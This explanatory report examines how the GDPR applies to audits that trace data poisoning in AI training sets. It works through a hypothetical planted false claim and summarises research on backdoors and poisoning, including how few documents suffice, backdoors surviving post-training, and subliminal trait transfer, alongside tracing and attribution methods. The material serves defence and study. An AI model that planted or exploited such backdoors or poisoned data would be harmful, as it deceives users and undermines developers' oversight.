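# Privacy law and audits of who and what shaped an AI model's training data

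## What is a training-data audit, and when does privacy law apply to it?

A training-data audit examines where an AI model's training data came from, who supplied or altered them, and what effect they had. A developer might want one because of a copyright dispute, because its model keeps getting something wrong, or because it suspects data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data to change how a model behaves. Someone investigating suspected poisoning will want to search records about web authors, users and paid workers, and many of those records concern identifiable people. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) restricts what organisations may do with such records, including keeping and searching them as well as publishing them.

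### How data reach a model

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour with examples, automated tests and people's judgements about which answers are better. Data enter at both stages by several routes.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the sources of that model's training data, which included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Some of the data came from public collections, notably Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. Anthropic also ran its own crawler from March 2024 to July 2026, licensed material from rights holders, obtained private datasets from other companies and acquired physical texts. Users contribute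 data when they press a feedback button or agree to let the company train on their chats. Employees contribute through their use of internal models, and other AI models generate some of the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also describes paid annotators from outside platforms who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures.

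These routes leave different records. A crawl records an address and a date, but rarely a verified author. A bought dataset comes with whatever history the seller kept. Feedback is linked to an account, and an annotator's rankings are linked to a worker number and, through it, a payment record. So a developer tends to know more about the people who use its product or work for it than about the much larger group of strangers who wrote most of its data.

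### A planted claim

Suppose a developer finds its chatbot repeating the false claim that a certain voting-machine maker has been convicted of fraud. The developer's Irish subsidiary, which runs the service in Europe, leads the investigation. The investigators suspect 250 web pages across 40 sites in the training crawl, 60 user accounts that gave a thumbs-up to answers containing the claim, and 3 annotators from an outside platform who ranked such answers above correct ones.

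The developer has only suspicions. Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its sources can produce a list like this, but some entries may be wrong. Some of the 40 sites may have copied the story in good faith, some of the 60 users may believe it, and an annotator who ranked badly may have been tired.

The developer could be asking what shaped the model, meaning which documents, domains and datasets taught it the claim, or who shaped it, meaning which authors, account holders, annotators or staff put the material there. Technical standards for provenance (the recorded origin and handling of a piece of data) already distinguish the two. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording how people's contributions change AI systems, describes the W3C PROV family of standards as representing entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as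 a file, an activity is something that happens to it, such as a crawl or a filtering step, and an agent is whoever bears responsibility.

To repair the model, the developer needs to find the 250 pages, remove them, retrain and test again. Much of that work involves only the what-question, because the developer can do it with addresses, crawl dates and digital fingerprints of the text, without knowing who wrote the pages. The who-question becomes pressing when the developer wants to prevent the problem from recurring. If the 3 annotators are still at work, discarding their old rankings won't help much. If the 40 sites belong to a single manipulation campaign, a coordinated effort to influence what the model learns, the people behind it can create another site once the developer blocks those 40.

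The questions are harder to separate than they look, though. The developer can establish that 40 sites have one operator without knowing the operator's name, but it needs an identifier that stays constant across the sites, such as a shared advertising account. If that identifier singles out one individual, that is enough for the GDPR to apply.

### Which records are personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The article gives names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers as examples. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter on how the regulation fits AI systems, explains that the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, whether or not they are private. A person is identified once someone can distinguish them from everyone else in a group,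 even without a name. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The definition does not cover companies or dead people.

Applied to the planted claim, the definition gives roughly these results.

| Record in the case | Personal data? |
|---|---|
| Page address, crawl date, fingerprint of the text | Often not on their own; yes if they lead to a person, as with a blog at its owner's name |
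| Byline on a page | Yes, even though anyone can read it; a pen name too, if someone could reasonably find the writer |
| Registered owner of a site | No for a company's details alone; yes for an individual |
| Username and feedback history | Yes, where the developer can connect the account to a person |
| IP address in a server log | Usually yes |
| Annotator's worker number and rankings | Yes for the platform, which holds the names; probably for the developer too, if it can get them |
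| Investigator's note that two accounts share an operator | Yes, if it concerns identifiable people |

The entry on IP addresses rests on the *Breyer* case. A website operator had logged dynamic IP addresses, the temporary numbers that internet providers assign to their customers, and could not match them to people by itself. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, still held that the addresses were personal data because, as *AI Meets the GDPR* recounts, German law gave the operator a way to get the missing information from the internet provider, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack. The same reasoning applies to a poisoning investigation. A legal way to identify the attacker helps make every IP address in the log personal data, including those of people who had no part in the attack.

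The note in the last row matters because the audit created it. An investigation of this kind produces new personal data as well as consulting existing data, and the new data are more damaging. A record that account 17 liked an answer is trivial, but a note that the account probably belongs to a manipulation campaign is an accusation that may be false.

Replacing workers' names with numbers and keeping the key elsewhere is pseudonymisation under Article 4(5). The numbered records generally remain personal data for whoever holds the key, but they may not be personal data for someone with no realistic way of getting it.

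Nearly everything an auditor does with personal data by computer counts as processing. Article 4(2) defines processing to include storage, retrieval, consultation, combination and erasure, so even deleting a suspect page with a byline counts. Article 3(1) covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the processing happens and wherever the people concerned live. Since the Irish subsidiary runs the investigation, the many authors who live outside the EU have the same protection as those who live in it. A developer with no European establishment would come under the regulation only if its processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

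The EU's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data that could identify somebody would not always count as personal. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

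### How much personal data a web corpus holds

A developer who asks only the what-question, and leaves the accounts and annotators alone, would avoid privacy law only if web corpora held little personal data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much there is in DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators drew from Common Crawl's snapshots for 2014 to 2022. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The team downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool (12.8 million items), used software and keyword searches to flag likely personal information, checked the flagged items by hand, and extrapolated to the whole collection.

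To count résumés, for example, the team ran a keyword search that returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and fake documents left 805. The team then searched for each person online and found 168 matches, counting only those where a public profile or news item shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. Scaled up to the full collection, this gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of people with a public presence online. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search misses some résumés and some real people have no public profile. Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details. Some disclosed religion, disability or a criminal record, and some included other people's details, such as a referee's phone number or a child's date of birth.

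To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's curators made their download tool blur faces by default, using a face detector whose results come with the dataset. Hong and colleagues ran a commercial detector over 100,000 random images, then checked by hand those where only the commercial tool had found a face. They found 854 images with a real human face that the curators' detector had missed, which implies at least 100 million such images in the whole collection. Most of these faces are small and of low quality, so a stranger could recognise far fewer people than that figure suggests.

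In the sample, the software flagged names in 1.3 million captions, email addresses in about 16,000 and IP addresses in 494, but inspection showed that many of these detections were false positives. The hand-checked counts are smaller but more reliable. They include 142 items that paired a person's full name with words about their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. None of these rates carries over directly to the text used to train a chatbot, because CommonPool is a collection of images and the team's text searches were mostly in English. Chatbot training data probably contains fewer faces and more bylines.

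Most of the validated résumés sat on image-hosting and similar sites, so the address identified the host, not the person who had uploaded the document or the person it described. Hong and colleagues treat these as separate roles, and an auditor who confuses them could accuse the victim of causing the leak. By April 2025, about two years after the curators had downloaded every image, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed. Their captions and addresses remained in the dataset, but the pictures were no longer available at those links. A developer that waits two years to examine its 250 suspect pages may find that many of them have changed or gone, unless it kept copies.

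The study raised the same privacy problem that it documents, because to show that the résumés belonged to real people, the researchers had to look those people up. They stored the images on a secure server and disguised the published examples, but the work still required them to handle personal data and, in places, to identify someone.

In Europe, it makes little difference that the material was already public. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, as Hong and colleagues point out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators and issues common guidance, takes the same approach to scraped data in *Guidelines 03/2026* (July 2026), a draft about collecting web pages to train generative AI. Where a dataset mixes personal and other data, the EDPB applies the regulation to the personal part. It also concedes that a developer may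 struggle to work out exactly whose data it holds. The 250 pages in the case will contain people's names, quotations and comments. Asking only what shaped the model therefore reduces the developer's exposure to privacy law but seldom removes it.

### The rules an audit has to meet

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed (Article 4(7)). For the planted claim, that is the developer, or its Irish subsidiary if the subsidiary actually makes those decisions. If someone else scraped the data first, the EDPB holds each party responsible, in principle, for its own processing. An outside auditor who works strictly to the developer's instructions would normally be a processor, acting on the controller's behalf. A researcher who takes a copy of the data and chooses the questions would also be a controller.

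Three principles in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cause audits the most trouble. Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)) allows a controller to keep data in identifiable form only as long as necessary for the purpose.

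The controller also needs a legal basis, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6 that make processing lawful, such as consent or a legal obligation. A private developer would most likely rely on legitimate interest (Article 6(1)(f)), which requires a lawful interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a balancing test against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Article 9 also prohibits processing special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and health, unless a listed exception applies. An auditor investigating a claim about rigged voting machines could easily come across such data.

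Applying privacy law also requires the kind of records that an audit uses. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a proposal for tracking data that organisations share with one another, argues that auditors cannot apply American legislation if nobody has to keep a record of what data moved, where they came from and where they went. The legislation it discusses includes a bill to stop law enforcement agencies from acquiring people's data from brokers. Article 5(2) of the GDPR similarly makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it has followed the regulation's data protection principles.

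These rules could forbid the audit, restrict how it is done, or allow it but still be cited as a reason not to do it. If they forbid it, the developer should never have kept the logs, or may not search them for this purpose, and the planted claim will remain unexplained. If they restrict it, the investigation can go ahead with limits on how long the logs are kept, who sees a name, and how strong the suspicion must be before it starts. In the third case, the law allows the audit, but the developer cites privacy because it doesn't want to investigate or doesn't want anyone else to.

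## How is planted data traced to its source, and which records does that take?

Whether privacy law obstructs an audit depends first on which records the auditor needs. Some tracing methods work with text and web addresses, while others require the developer to know which account or worker supplied each item. All of them must find a very small amount of planted material in a very large collection.

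### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so bigger models looked safer. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain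 phrase. A hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. The team trained 72 models in total, including variations in the amount of clean text and three repeats of each set-up.

The 250 documents worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

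Spot checks are therefore nearly useless to an auditor. In a collection of 3 billion documents, a random sample of a million would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including even one planted document. The auditor has to search the whole collection, which is possible only if the developer still has it.

The result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Claude Opus 5 was also trained on at least 38 times as much text as their largest model. Three studies from 2026 address some of these gaps, but their findings are mixed.

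In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that could run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the post-training. With one kind of trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind, the largest agent did so for only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor. These figures come from poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 100 million tokens, which is far more than 250 documents. At the lowest rate the team tried, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

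An attacker who plants a false claim about a voting-machine maker, unlike one who plants a backdoor, wants everyone to see it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the false claim in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated strangers' comments on web pages and estimated that on 0.13% of pages, a stranger could post a comment that would survive a typical developer's text extraction and filtering and enter the training data. They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Before post-training, the poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean post-training reduced the gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

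In larger models, the backdoor was stronger and the planted preference faded more. This may be because ordinary post-training gives a model many chances to unlearn a general bias, but few to unlearn a reaction to a trigger that never appears in that training. Whatever the reason, a developer that finds 250 pages containing the false claim shouldn't assume those pages caused its chatbot to repeat it.

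The amount of clean data can matter too, at least in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was replying in German to someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned it from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Another model, trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and nothing else, never showed the behaviour. This suggests that testing a suspect batch by training a copy of the model on it alone could miss harm that the batch does once the developer mixes it with clean data.

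### Matching an answer to the training text

The most direct way to trace an answer is to search the training data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. It works in five steps:

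1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word somewhere in the training data. This is fast because the team sorted the text in advance, rather as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can jump to the right place.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. An answer of 400 tokens yields at most 20.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
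4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by relevance to the question and answer, using a standard search-engine formula.

For most documents from pretraining, the user can also see the address of the original web page. If the chatbot repeats a sentence about the voting-machine maker's conviction, the developer could trace it to a page within seconds. The developer would need to change step 3, though, because showing 10 random matches would hide most of the 250 pages.

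This kind of search works less well on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a method designed to handle such changes. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short pieces that many documents share.

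Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not prove the model learned the claim from that page. The model may have learned it from a paraphrase that the search missed, while the matching page had no effect. They acknowledge a privacy risk as well, since making training data easy to search makes the personal information in it easier to find.

### Estimating what each document did

Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how a model would change if the developer removed one training example and trained it again. The formula, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set it out, is:

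I(i) = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

- **I(i)** is the influence score of training example i.
- **f** is whatever the auditor wants to explain. Here it could be the model's loss on the false claim, a number that is low when the model finds the claim likely.
- **∇f** is the gradient of f, a list showing how much f would change if each parameter went up slightly. The raised T turns this list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.
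- **ℓᵢ** is the model's loss on training example i, and **∇ℓᵢ** is its gradient.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table describing how the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, **H⁻¹**, converts the pull of one example into the shift in parameters that removing it would cause.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in f after removal. A large positive score for a page therefore means that the model would assign the false claim a lower probability if it were trained without that page. The auditor scores every document and examines those with the highest scores.

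In practice, the formula has to be modified. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that the Hessian of a large neural network generally has no inverse and is too big to compute directly. Researchers usually substitute an approximation and add a small constant to make it invertible.

Storage is another obstacle. An auditor with many questions would want to compute each document's gradient once and keep it, but for a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. Gradients for 3.2 billion documents would take up about 51 million terabytes. Heo and colleagues compressed each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, which would reduce the total to about 51 terabytes. They tested the method on fine-tuning data, and they checked the scores by retraining only for GPT-2, a small, old model. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they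 checked whether the compressed scores agreed with uncompressed ones, which are themselves estimates.

The auditor can also work in the opposite direction, with less computation, by making the model unlearn the suspicious answer and then looking for training documents that the altered model predicts less well than before. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) extends this approach to open-ended text and improves it by also training the model towards the answer. The method requires the training documents but not a stored gradient for each one.

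Influence functions also work poorly for tracing a planted campaign. If 250 pages make the same claim, removing any one of them barely changes the model, so each page may get a low score even though the model learned the claim from all of them together.

### Removing groups and seeing what changes

An auditor can avoid this problem by testing groups of documents. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach for image recognition and malware detection. The paper's tool starts from one mistake that the attack caused. It clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a quick approximation of retraining to remove a cluster's influence from the model. If this does nothing to undo the mistake, the tool rules out the examples in that cluster. It then splits what remains and repeats the process until only the responsible examples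 are left.

Across six types of attack, more than 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged more than 96.8% of all poisoned examples (its recall). Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures in one of the team's simpler tests. On a larger image collection, the influence calculation still hadn't finished after 15 days.

We shouldn't expect the tool to be as accurate on a chatbot's pretraining data. If it were, about 4 of every 250 pages it flagged would not have been planted, and it would miss about 8 of every 250 planted pages. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion* that missed examples can bring a backdoor back even after full retraining. Eight pages would be far too few to create the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, but other behaviours may need fewer pages than that backdoor did.

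The tool identifies training examples, but Shan and colleagues note that tracing those examples to a supplier or a breached server requires logs of where the data came from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that traces an attack directly to the contributors. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send the server only their changes to it. The server saves those changes at intervals. After an attack, it adds up how far each participant's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

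That score alone would flag honest participants, because someone with a lot of data about voting machines will influence all of the model's output on that subject. The method calculates a second score, using an unrelated input with the same wrong label. Honest participants with a lot of relevant data score high on both, while attackers score high mainly on the first. Clustering then separates the groups.

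Testing contributors one at a time can fail in the same way as testing pages one at a time. *UTrace* (2024) proves that even fully retraining a model without one contributor's data may not expose a poisoner. If all three annotators in the voting-machine case pushed the same claim, dropping one would leave the other two, and the model might not change.

### Looking for coordination

The methods so far start from the model's behaviour. An investigator can also start from the suppliers and check whether the 40 sites or the 60 accounts are acting together. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to do this. The investigator picks traces that independent people would rarely have in common, links the accounts that share them, and looks for tight clusters in the resulting network.

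For the sites, such traces could include a shared advertising account, registration on the same day, or the same unusual spelling mistake. For the accounts, they could include a shared IP address, a shared creation date, or a habit of rating the same answers within minutes of each other. Rare traces should count for more than common ones, because thousands of unrelated sites use the same hosting company. The investigator also needs a comparison group, since sixty users who approved of the same answer on the same evening may all have watched the same news programme.

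Timing also helps with web pages. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. If the false claim appeared on 30 old pages in the same week, that is a useful clue, and the developer can find it without knowing anyone's name. To do so, the developer must have kept earlier copies of the pages, or at least dated fingerprints of them.

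| Method | Records it needs | Are they personal data? | "What" or "who"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | The full training text in searchable form; page addresses | Often, because pages name people | What |
| Influence functions | The model, plus the training text or a stored gradient for each document | The text often; a gradient possibly, if it leads back to a page about someone | What |
| Clustering and unlearning | The model, the training process and all the training data; origin logs to go further | Often; logs too, if a supplier is an individual | What; who only with the logs |
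| Scoring contributors | Saved model changes for each participant | Yes, if the developer can connect a participant to a person | Who, as an account or device |
| Detecting coordination | Account histories, IP addresses, times, site registrations | Usually | Who, as a group that may remain nameless |

### Can the auditor just read the data?

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that planted data doesn't always look suspicious, so developers need records of where their training text came from. Without such records, a developer could still find and delete the 250 pages by reading the text, because those pages state the false claim openly.

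Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers, which they filtered and used to train a "student" model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, and a reader could have checked every line of the data without finding a reason to reject it.

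The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same underlying model, so an ordinary website owner couldn't easily exploit it. The risk lies mainly in AI-generated data, which developers now use in large amounts. A record of which model produced each dataset, what starting point that model was trained from, and what instructions it was given would help trace the source. Such a record usually concerns no identifiable person, so privacy law gives developers little reason not to keep it.

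Someone without access to the developer's records can sometimes learn a little from the model itself. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with a whole dataset by meaning and word choice. The test could detect fine-tuning on a medical or legal dataset even after someone paraphrased the data or trained a second model to imitate the first. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that when one image generator is trained to imitate another, tests for individual pictures perform near chance, but comparing whole collections still works.

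Data owners can make tracing easier by marking their documents in advance. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that inserts invisible characters into documents and later checks whether a model reproduces them. The owner receives a set of random marks, uses one and holds back the rest for comparison. If the owner has 100 marks and makes a claim only when the used one ranks first, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. In experiments, the method detected 96.7% of cases with no false alarms. It relies on a trusted body to keep a register of the marks and assumes that the developer doesn't deliberately remove them.

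These tests suit a publisher who suspects that a company took its archive. They are much less useful to a developer investigating poisoning, because they require a candidate dataset and cannot identify who planted the data. Huang and colleagues add that the patterns their audit relies on could also help someone extract private data from the model.

### Did training cause it, or a web search?

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot may repeat a false claim that it found in a search rather than learned in training. The best-known dispute about planted propaganda is largely about which of these happened.

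In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, using neutral questions, leading questions and requests a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time, and seven of them cited Pravda articles directly. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with material for them to absorb.

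*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Misinformation Review, 2025), by contrast, found little sign that chatbots had been successfully manipulated. Of the answers collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mostly where reliable outlets had written little on the subject, and the paper concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information with whatever they could find.

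The gap between 33% and 5% is partly due to the questions asked. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and included prompts meant to draw them out, so its figure shows how chatbots behave under pressure and is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Both teams tested the chatbots from outside, without access to the training data. A citation to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot found the page in a search, but poor evidence that the page changed the model. The information-gap explanation doesn't rule out intent, since a propagandist could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers.

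A developer can do better because it can turn off the search function. If the chatbot still makes the claim about the voting-machine maker, the claim is probably in the model. If it stops, the developer should look at the log of pages that the chatbot retrieved. Dates also help, because a page that first appeared after the last crawl cannot have been in the crawled training data. Tracing a claim to live search takes different records from tracing it to training data. A search log records what a particular user asked, which may be more sensitive than anything on the page. An auditor who finds that the problem lies in live search has no need to examine annotators.

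### From a document to a culprit

A developer that has done all this well knows that the claim is in the model and that removing the 250 pages makes it go away, but it still doesn't know who is responsible.

In the attack that Graf and colleagues studied, the planted text sits in a comment on someone else's site, so the byline and the site registration both lead to a victim. Account records can also mislead. Jia and colleagues note that a malicious participant may be a fake one or a genuine one that an attacker has taken over. The traces look the same in either case, so they can lead to an account holder who did nothing wrong.

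Tracing also can't distinguish the site that invented the story from the sites that copied it in good faith, because it measures only each page's effect on the model. If 39 of the 40 sites copied the story from the other one, the most influential page could easily be on one of those 39. Earlier crawls might show which site published first, although the first copy a crawler found isn't necessarily the original.

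Shan and colleagues require high precision because tracing mistakes can lead to false accusations. But correctly identifying the pages behind a false claim doesn't show that their owners meant to deceive. Even if 98.4% of the flagged pages contributed to the claim, the share whose owners intended to deceive could be very small. To show intent, the developer would need evidence such as payments, messages or instructions between the site owners, which it seldom has.

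## Does data minimisation stop a developer from keeping those records?

Whether data minimisation lets a developer keep these records depends mainly on the developer's stated purpose, because the test is whether that purpose requires them. A model can learn to predict text without the address of a web page, the date of the crawl or the account behind a thumbs-up, so a developer that states training as its only purpose will struggle to justify keeping account numbers alongside feedback. An investigator tracing a planted claim may need all three, so the account numbers may be necessary if the developer has also stated that it keeps records to detect and investigate poisoning.

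Data minimisation doesn't cap the amount of data either. The EDPB accepts in its draft web-scraping guidelines that developers may train on very large volumes, provided they leave out personal data they don't need. France's privacy regulator, CNIL, adds in *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024) that if two techniques give the same result, the developer must prefer the one that uses less personal data. CNIL was writing about building AI systems, but applied to an audit, its advice would mean searching for the false claim by text and web address before opening anyone's account history.

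Defence against poisoning is a purpose that regulators already recognise. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure, and CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) recommends that AI developers do this by checking how reliable their sources and annotations are, logging changes to datasets so that they can detect poisoning, and keeping traces of the dataset version behind each model. CNIL leaves each developer to decide which measures its risks call for. A "trace" could also be as little as one fingerprint of the whole dataset, which would show that someone had altered the data but not what the altered pages said.

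### "We may need it one day"

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, tells organisations not to collect personal data merely because it might be useful one day. But it lets them hold data for a foreseeable event, even one that may never happen, if they can justify doing so. Its example is an employer that records the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, because it would need them urgently after an accident. Recording the blood groups of office staff as well would probably be excessive.

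Poisoning is foreseeable in this sense, because 250 documents were enough to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The blood-group example suggests that a developer should justify its records separately for each route by which data arrive. Feedback buttons and open comment sections let strangers put material into the training data, so detailed records about the people behind that material would be easier to defend than similar records for a licensed archive of old books.

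The ICO's guidance on storage limitation rules out keeping data indefinitely "just in case", or where there is only a small possibility of using them. This is somewhat at odds with the blood-group example, since a careful employer may also have only a small chance of needing the information. Perhaps the difference is that the blood-group records are few and someone could die without them.

The ICO's example of security cameras is more helpful on how long to keep records. A bank may need to keep cash machine footage for several weeks, because a fraud victim may not notice the fraud until a statement arrives. A pub can delete its footage sooner, because incidents there come to light quickly. Poisoned training data can go unnoticed for far longer. By the time Anthropic's crawl for Claude Opus 5 ended, pages from its first month were over two years old. That is a reason to keep crawl records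 for years, though not indefinitely.

The ICO interprets Britain's version of the GDPR, and its guidance doesn't bind the Irish regulator that would supervise the developer in the voting-machine case. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) concerns the EU GDPR, which the Irish regulator also applies, and reaches a similar conclusion. Developers should in principle delete training data once they no longer need them for daily work. But CNIL accepts that stored training data can make audits possible, and that longer storage may be justified where general information about the dataset would not achieve a similar result. The developer must then keep only the necessary data, store them apart from its working datasets and restrict access. Storage can last from a few months to several years, depending on the risk.

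A planted claim easily meets the condition about general information, because no statistical summary of 3 billion documents will reveal 250 of them. The developer might have more trouble with the rest of CNIL's reasoning, which concerns systems whose failure could seriously affect people. It would have to explain why a chatbot that makes false claims about voting machines is such a system. CNIL also does not let developers extend storage indefinitely by starting one new development phase after another. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in *Digi* that a company could not keep customer data in a test database after finishing its tests and corrections.

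Moving data offline does not get round the time limit, and pseudonymising them usually doesn't either. The ICO points out that data moved offline have not been deleted, and that pseudonymised data usually still permit identification. Organisations may keep data indefinitely for research, but only if research is the sole purpose, and they cannot later use the data for decisions about particular people. A developer that kept its feedback logs indefinitely as "research" could not use them to suspend the 60 accounts.

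### Which parts of a record to keep

Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. By default, a system should process only the personal data necessary for each purpose, and this limit also applies to how long the data are stored and who can access them. So a developer has to decide field by field what to keep, rather than keeping or deleting the logs as a whole.

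Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, distinguish removing whole records from removing or blurring details within each record. If the developer kept a random tenth of its records, an audit would have only about 25 of the 250 pages and 6 of the 60 accounts to examine. If the developer kept every record but dropped users' locations and device types, the audit would still have all of them. Staab and colleagues also note that removing records does not protect the people whose records remain. Removing or blurring details is therefore usually the better choice, unless it removes the detail that would have connected the accounts.

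### Filter the pages, but list where they came from

Some of the advice in the EDPB's draft guidelines would remove evidence, and some would preserve it. The EDPB advises developers to set precise criteria before scraping and to exclude sites that clearly oppose it. During and after collection, developers should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, pseudonymise the rest where feasible, and delete or anonymise unnecessary personal data as soon as possible. The EDPB also suggests leaving out some of the extra data that a social network's technical interface gives to scrapers but not to ordinary visitors, such as timestamps, although precise posting times are among the better signs that several accounts are working together.

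The same draft recommends choosing reliable sources and recording when each item was scraped. It says it is good practice to publish a searchable list of the domain names and addresses of scraped pages, with the date or period of collection. The EDPB's stated reasons are accuracy and transparency rather than poisoning, but someone investigating poisoning would ask for exactly such a list. The EDPB also suggests checking random samples for factual errors, but this would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned pages.

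These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the filters apply to what a page contains and the list records where the page came from. Filtering needn't harm text matching either, since the investigator has to search the filtered text, which is what the model was trained on. But filtering does remove clues about who was responsible. If the 40 sites all gave the same contact number, deleting phone numbers would erase the link between them. Replacing each number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, would preserve the link.

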